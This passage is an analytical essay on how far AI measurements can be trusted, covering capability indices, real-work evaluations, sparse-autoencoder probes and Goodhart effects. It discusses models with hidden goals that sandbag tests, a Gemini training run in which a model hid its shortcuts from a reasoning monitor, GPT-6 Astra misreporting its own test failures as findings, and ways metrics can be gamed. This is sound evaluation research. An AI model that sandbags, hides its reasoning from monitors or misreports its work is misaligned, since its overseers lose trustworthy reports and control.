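The review was "relatively lightweight" and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

It is consistent to accept the conclusion while rejecting most of the argument for it, because the risk depends both on the chance that a model has a hidden goal and on the chance that such a model could do catastrophic harm. If the chance that it could do such harm is 1%, the figures from the earlier table give an overall risk of about 0.01% when the detector catches 90% of cases and 0.09% when it catches 20%. Both risks are small, but they would rise to 0.6% and 4.3% if a more capable model had a 50% chance of being able to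 do such harm. A poor detector matters less while models are too limited to do much harm, so the same clean results would be less reassuring for a stronger model.

The detection problem partly affects the argument from limited capability, because a model with a hidden goal might *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly on capability tests. The evidence of limited capability would then have the same weakness as the evidence of good intentions. The capability evidence is probably still stronger, because the model would have to hold back consistently in ordinary work as well as in tests.

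METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May about a different danger, that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model might cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. It agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this and said it would probably have disagreed if it had only that evidence. It could also draw on its own evaluations and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field since its release. Months of use without an incident are weaker evidence about hidden goals, because a model waiting for a better opportunity would have the same record.

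## Usefulness in decisions as evidence

People usually test an AI model because they have to decide something, such as whether to release it, which model to buy, or whether to tighten their safeguards. If a measure helps them decide better than they would have without it, that is evidence for the measure, even when nobody can check the property it is meant to capture. But this evidence applies only to decisions of that kind, and only if the measure keeps helping after people start acting on it.

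### From a score to a decision

Michael Kane, whose approach builds on Messick's, breaks the argument from a score to a decision into a chain of inferences, each needing its own evidence. Suppose a company wants a language model to answer customers' billing questions, and the model gets 92 of 100 test questions right.

| Step | Conclusion | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The model really answered 92 questions correctly | A faulty answer key, or questions that leaked into training |
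| Generalisation | It would get about 92% of all such test questions right | Too few questions, or an odd selection of them |
| Extrapolation | It would get about 92% of real customers' questions right | Customers who leave out details or ask two things at once |
| Decision | The company should let it answer customers | Mistakes that cost more than the model saves |

More questions of the same kind would help only with the second step, where 100 questions leave a margin of error of about five percentage points.

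The last step depends on costs as well as success rates. Suppose an employee costs £3 per question and makes no mistakes, while the model costs almost nothing to run but each of its wrong answers costs £20 to put right. At a 92% success rate, mistakes cost an average of £1.60 per question, so the company should use the model. If the success rate with real customers is only 80%, mistakes cost £4 per question and the company should keep the employee. The same is true if the model reaches 92% but each wrong answer costs £50, since mistakes again cost £4 per question. A company that only wanted drafts for its staff to correct might find the model useful in all three cases.

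### One scale, two uses

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, put a capability scale through all four steps. The aim was to estimate how fast AI has become cheaper. From January 2025 to July 2026, the list prices of individual models fell by only about 7% a year. But companies kept releasing better models at about the price of the ones they surpassed, so customers were getting more for their money. To capture this, Zhu compared prices at equal capability:

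$$\log p = \alpha + \beta\theta + \delta_t + \varepsilon$$

Here $p$ is a model's price per token, $\theta$ is its capability, $\beta$ is how steeply prices rise with capability, $\delta_t$ is the general price level in month $t$, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Zhu's main estimate is that the price of a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year.

The first step revealed a problem with the capability scale, which was fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. Zhu could test nine of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones, and six showed signs of working differently for models from different years. Leaked questions would produce this pattern, but other differences between older and newer models might too. At the second step, the data were too sparse to show whether capability is one quantity or several.

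The scale passed the third step easily. Its values correlate at 0.88 with release dates and at 0.93 with the Epoch index, but Zhu points out that almost any reasonable measure would correlate about as strongly. A stricter check compared the scale with answers to individual questions on five benchmarks. On chess puzzles, the agreement was close to zero.

Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six suspect benchmarks. The old and new rankings of models correlated at 0.998. When Zhu didn't allow for errors in the capability estimates, the estimated yearly fall in price went from 59% to 32%. With the main method, which does allow for them, it went from 40% to 29%, a change small enough to be chance. A customer who wants the most capable model can use either version of the scale, but a statistical agency adjusting an inflation figure can't treat the two as interchangeable. Its result depends on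 the size of the gaps between models, and near-perfect agreement on their order is almost no evidence that the two versions agree on the gaps.

### An index as a sign of faster AI research

Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch index and reports it in system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. It does this partly to judge whether AI has begun to speed up AI research. If AI systems did a growing share of the research, new models should start to score above the old trend. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public commitments on matching safeguards to capabilities, a doubling of the pace of progress counts as a dramatic acceleration.

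Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was about 5.8 points above the trend. The trend had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, so the model was roughly five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7 followed nine days later and was about 1.0 point above the trend, or less than a month ahead, which Anthropic considered within the margin of error.

The first two steps of the chain are hard for outsiders to check. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so its scores cannot be compared with Epoch's. Anthropic might also train its models on tasks that resemble its own benchmarks, which would raise the scores of newer models most.

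A single number also mixes abilities that may matter unequally for AI research. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch's public index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but that Fable leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. Someone interested in automated research would probably care more about the software engineering scores. The overall comparison is also fragile, since Mantell and Stewart (2026) give Fable 5.1 a score of 166 in *The Epoch Brief*, the same as Lee's score for Astra.

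Whether the pace has doubled depends on where one thinks the trend changed. Anthropic fitted two straight lines, one before the change and one after it.

| Model at which the trend changes | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

A threshold of 2 lies between these ratios. The higher ratio depends on the two-month gap between the announcements of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later, a line between the two models would have been half as steep, even though the models would have been the same.

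The inference from faster progress to its cause is weaker still. Anthropic attributed the jump to its human researchers' work, but a larger model or more computation could also have produced it. Scores on the index can also start rising faster without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, when models could do little research by themselves, and linked the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

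Opus 4.7 returned to the old trend, but that doesn't establish that Mythos Preview was a one-off. Anthropic developed the two models at about the same time, so Mythos Preview can't have helped much with Opus 4.7. A better test would be a model that researchers built over many months with Mythos Preview's help.

Anthropic also asked its staff how much more productive AI made them, in an informal Slack poll used for the 2026 system cards. The poll received 130 responses, and Anthropic warned that quick reactions to such a question were unlikely to give reliable figures. METR had reviewed a survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found it weak evidence because of its size, wording and coarse answer options, and because people find such estimates hard to make.

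Even an accurate figure for productivity needs converting into a figure for progress. If a share $c$ of research time goes on writing code, AI makes that part $s$ times as fast, and the rest stays as slow as before, then the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-c) + c/s}$$

If researchers spend half their time coding, coding four times as fast makes their research 1.6 times as fast, and infinitely fast coding would only double its speed. Readers made a similar point in reply to a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, about Anthropic's productivity gains. One said they tested product ideas faster than before but found good ones about as often.

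Outsiders have to take much of the remaining evidence on trust. METR saw confidential material when it assessed the pace of research at Anthropic in October 2026, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes other measurements that companies could publish: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee a company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first and last are closer to the possible causes than an index is. If the index sped up while AI's share of the research stayed the same, something other than a change in that share would have to explain the speedup.

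For now, a model well above the trend is a good reason to investigate, but its distance above the trend is a poor measure of how much of the research AI is doing.

### Index scores and real work

An employer might use an index to predict which model will do better work. Epoch AI tried this with its own tasks, such as designing charts, planning research projects and drafting short articles. For each task, its staff listed the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work and graded the models' output by hand.

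*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October 2026 round, in which Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. The two models were also close on the index. A month later, Hong tested their successors in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). They roughly tied at the top of the index, but on Epoch's tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more. None of the six models tested met the employee standard.

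The gap is evidence against using the index to choose a model for this kind of work, but not very strong evidence. The October round had only 11 tasks, so an average gap of 17 points could come from two tasks on which one model met nearly every requirement and the other met nearly none. The graders also all worked at one organisation and shared its tastes.

The 65% figure also does not mean that AI can do 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues report that models often met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models' abilities. An editor would reject that work no matter how many other requirements it met.

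How much the 17 points matter therefore depends on the decision. An employer who wants to hand over a whole task without checking the result should turn down both models, but one who wants a first draft to correct could save a good deal of time by choosing the higher-scoring model. The tasks also change as models improve. Hong and colleagues removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models have mastered will make later average scores lower than they would otherwise be.

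The Remote Labor Index comes closer to a yes-or-no decision. AI agents complete real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators compare the results with a paid professional's. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports an automation rate, which is the share of projects on which the evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent's rate was 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026, according to Import AI (2026), the rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

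The capability index does better here. Mantell and Stewart ranked Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra joint first on it in October, and the two models also did about equally well on the freelance projects. But no one could have used the index to predict that the best automation rate would rise from 2.5% to over 40% in about a year. They would have needed to know how difficult freelance projects are on the index's scale, which would first require results from such projects.

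Different models lead on other sets of professional tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, although they found it bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, and left out large parts of the economy, such as government and real estate. Realistic tasks can also become less like real work as their designers prepare them. For APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from bankers, consultants and lawyers, the designers used language models to help make the tasks harder, and Epoch AI considers it unclear how much this made them differ from ordinary work.

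An employer with unusual work may learn more from grading ten of its own tasks than from any published ranking.

### Sparse autoencoders and simpler tools

Interpretability researchers can apply the same kind of test to a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They can check whether the features it finds in a language model help with a practical task, and whether they help more than a simpler tool would, even though nobody can check whether those are the model's true features.

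*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) tests whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help in training probes on 113 datasets. A probe that uses SAE features can't have more information than one that uses the model's activations directly, because the SAE calculates its features from those activations. So SAEs should have no advantage with unlimited clean data. They might have one when data are poor, if their features already correspond to the right concepts. The researchers therefore tested them with very few examples, with very unequal classes, with wrong labels, and with test data unlike the training data.

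SAE probes outperformed ordinary methods, such as logistic regression, on some datasets. To test whether this made them useful, the researchers imagined someone who chooses among several methods for each dataset by checking them on held-out examples. Adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. SAEs did help reveal mislabelled data and misleading patterns, but simple methods found similar problems.

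Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in March 2025. It tested whether probes could detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, while probes that used a few sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. Training SAEs specifically on chat data closed about half the gap. The team made SAE research a lower priority, though it did not call SAEs useless.

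Peng and colleagues replied in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) that these tests suit the simpler tools. To train a probe for harmful intent, someone must already have thought of harmful intent and collected labelled examples. An SAE needs no labels, so it can suggest concepts nobody was looking for. This distinction is fair and fits Kane's chain, since detecting a known concept and searching for an unknown one are different uses. Defenders of SAEs therefore need tests of discovery. A good one would compare how many hidden problems auditors find with an SAE and how many they find in the same time by reading the model's answers or searching its training data.

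These results are weaker evidence about whether the features are real. A probe can detect harmful requests without showing how the model represents harm, and an SAE could identify every true feature and still perform worse than the probe because it reconstructs the activations imperfectly.

### When people act on a measure

A measure can work well until people start rewarding it. Economists know this as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Part of the effect comes from selection alone. Suppose a score is the sum of the points that capability earns and the points that come from everything else, such as familiarity with the test format, and that the two are independent and follow bell curves. If their variances across models are $V_c$ and $V_b$, the share of a high scorer's lead that one should expect to be real is

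$$\frac{V_c}{V_c + V_b}$$

With $V_c = 9$ and $V_b = 1$, a model that scores 10 points above average is probably about 9 points better than average. If companies then compete for high scores and some train heavily on the format, $V_b$ might also grow to 9. A model with the same 10-point lead would then probably be only about 5 points better than average.

Training against a measure can do more damage, because the model may learn to evade it. Google described an accidental example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). Developers can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is taking a shortcut instead of doing the task. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to this reasoning by mistake. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

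A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have seen shortcuts fall by 61%. But the model also mentioned a smaller share of the shortcuts it took, so a monitor that relies on those mentions could have caught at most 63.6% of them, down from at most 88.8%. Part of the 61% fall came from this drop in mentions, so it overstates any real fall in shortcuts. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

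Companies can respond to a measure in the same way. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan replied that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

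凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Anthropic's three objections to OpenAI's proposal to limit AI models by their loss. First, loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Second, a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. A company near the limit would have a reason to do this, unlike a researcher who uses loss to improve a model. Third, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Anthropic's Jared Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

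In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports another Anthropic concern that companies could use the time under a limit to find better ways of training. A shared limit would also need a shared test. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the companies' loss curves but not the values, as oaoage explains.

Kaplan would track loss together with the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Several measures are harder to game than one if they have different weaknesses. But the ability to evade monitoring and the speedup of AI research are among the hardest properties to measure, and a company would have reasons to want low values on both.

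### Saying how a metric could be gamed

Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, propose that anyone who introduces a metric for explanations of AI systems should publish a short standard form with it. The form has fields for the property the metric is meant to measure, the metric's assumptions, the evidence for it and when it fails. Another field, "gaming risk", covers how an explanation method could score well without having more of the property.

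Their worked example is Deletion AUC, a metric for methods that claim to show which parts of an image a model relied on. A program blanks out the supposedly important parts step by step and records how fast the model's confidence drops. A fast drop is meant to show that those parts mattered. But a method could score well by picking the parts whose removal makes the image look most unnatural. The model would then lose confidence because it had never seen such an image, even if it had relied on other parts.

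Similar entries are easy to write for other measures.

| Measure | How it could look good without the property |
|---|---|
| Capability index | Train on tasks that resemble its benchmarks |
| Loss as a limit on development | Change the training so that loss looks worse but the model is no weaker |
| Shortcuts mentioned in written reasoning | Take shortcuts without mentioning them |
| Sparse probing of an SAE | Add features until one matches each label by chance |
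| Automation rate on freelance projects | Deliver files that satisfy an evaluator but fail in use |

Filling in the form takes little effort and gives reviewers something definite to test. For sparse probing, the obvious test is an SAE with a random encoder. But a metric's inventors fill in the form themselves, and they may not see the problem or may not want to. Somebody at Google could have predicted that penalising written reasoning would make it less informative, but the penalty was applied by accident, so a form would not have prevented it. Gipiškis and Kurasova also accept that their form can't settle what a good explanation is.

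### Whether usefulness is enough

If an index helps people choose models, or a probe catches harmful requests, it often doesn't matter whether "capability" or "harmful intent" names anything real. For example, a company that chooses a model by testing it on its own billing questions doesn't need a theory of reasoning, and its customers will soon complain if it has chosen badly.

A measure that has been useful can stop being useful when conditions change. Pretraining loss tracked progress for years, and Lorica notes that it has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks became obsolete. But GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same loss, and they score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index. Someone would have had to know why loss had been useful to foresee this gap, because reinforcement learning improves a model in ways that pretraining loss doesn't measure. Even a pragmatist therefore benefits from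 knowing what a measure responds to, because that helps predict which changes will make it unreliable.

The pragmatist can reply that people should keep checking a measure and drop it once it stops helping. That works if mistakes show up quickly and do limited harm. If a measure starts to mislead in one decision out of ten, a company that makes 50 decisions with it and sees how each turns out has a 99.5% chance of noticing at least one failure. But a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release may make only a few of these decisions a year, and a model with a hidden goal might show no sign of it until much later.

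Usefulness also has to be measured, because showing that an index improves decisions requires judging which decisions turned out well. Epoch's requirements and the freelance evaluators' verdicts are proxies for this too. Their advantage is that people can agree on them more easily than on "general capability", but an evaluator can still approve the design of a building that later leaks.

People can easily credit a useful measure with more than it has been shown to do. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (Jing, 2026) discusses a similar shift in the humanities, where a text passes a genuine but limited check and people then credit it with something stronger without new evidence. An index that helps a customer choose between two models has passed a limited check of this kind. Anyone who uses it as evidence that AI is speeding up its own development still has to supply the other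 steps in the argument.
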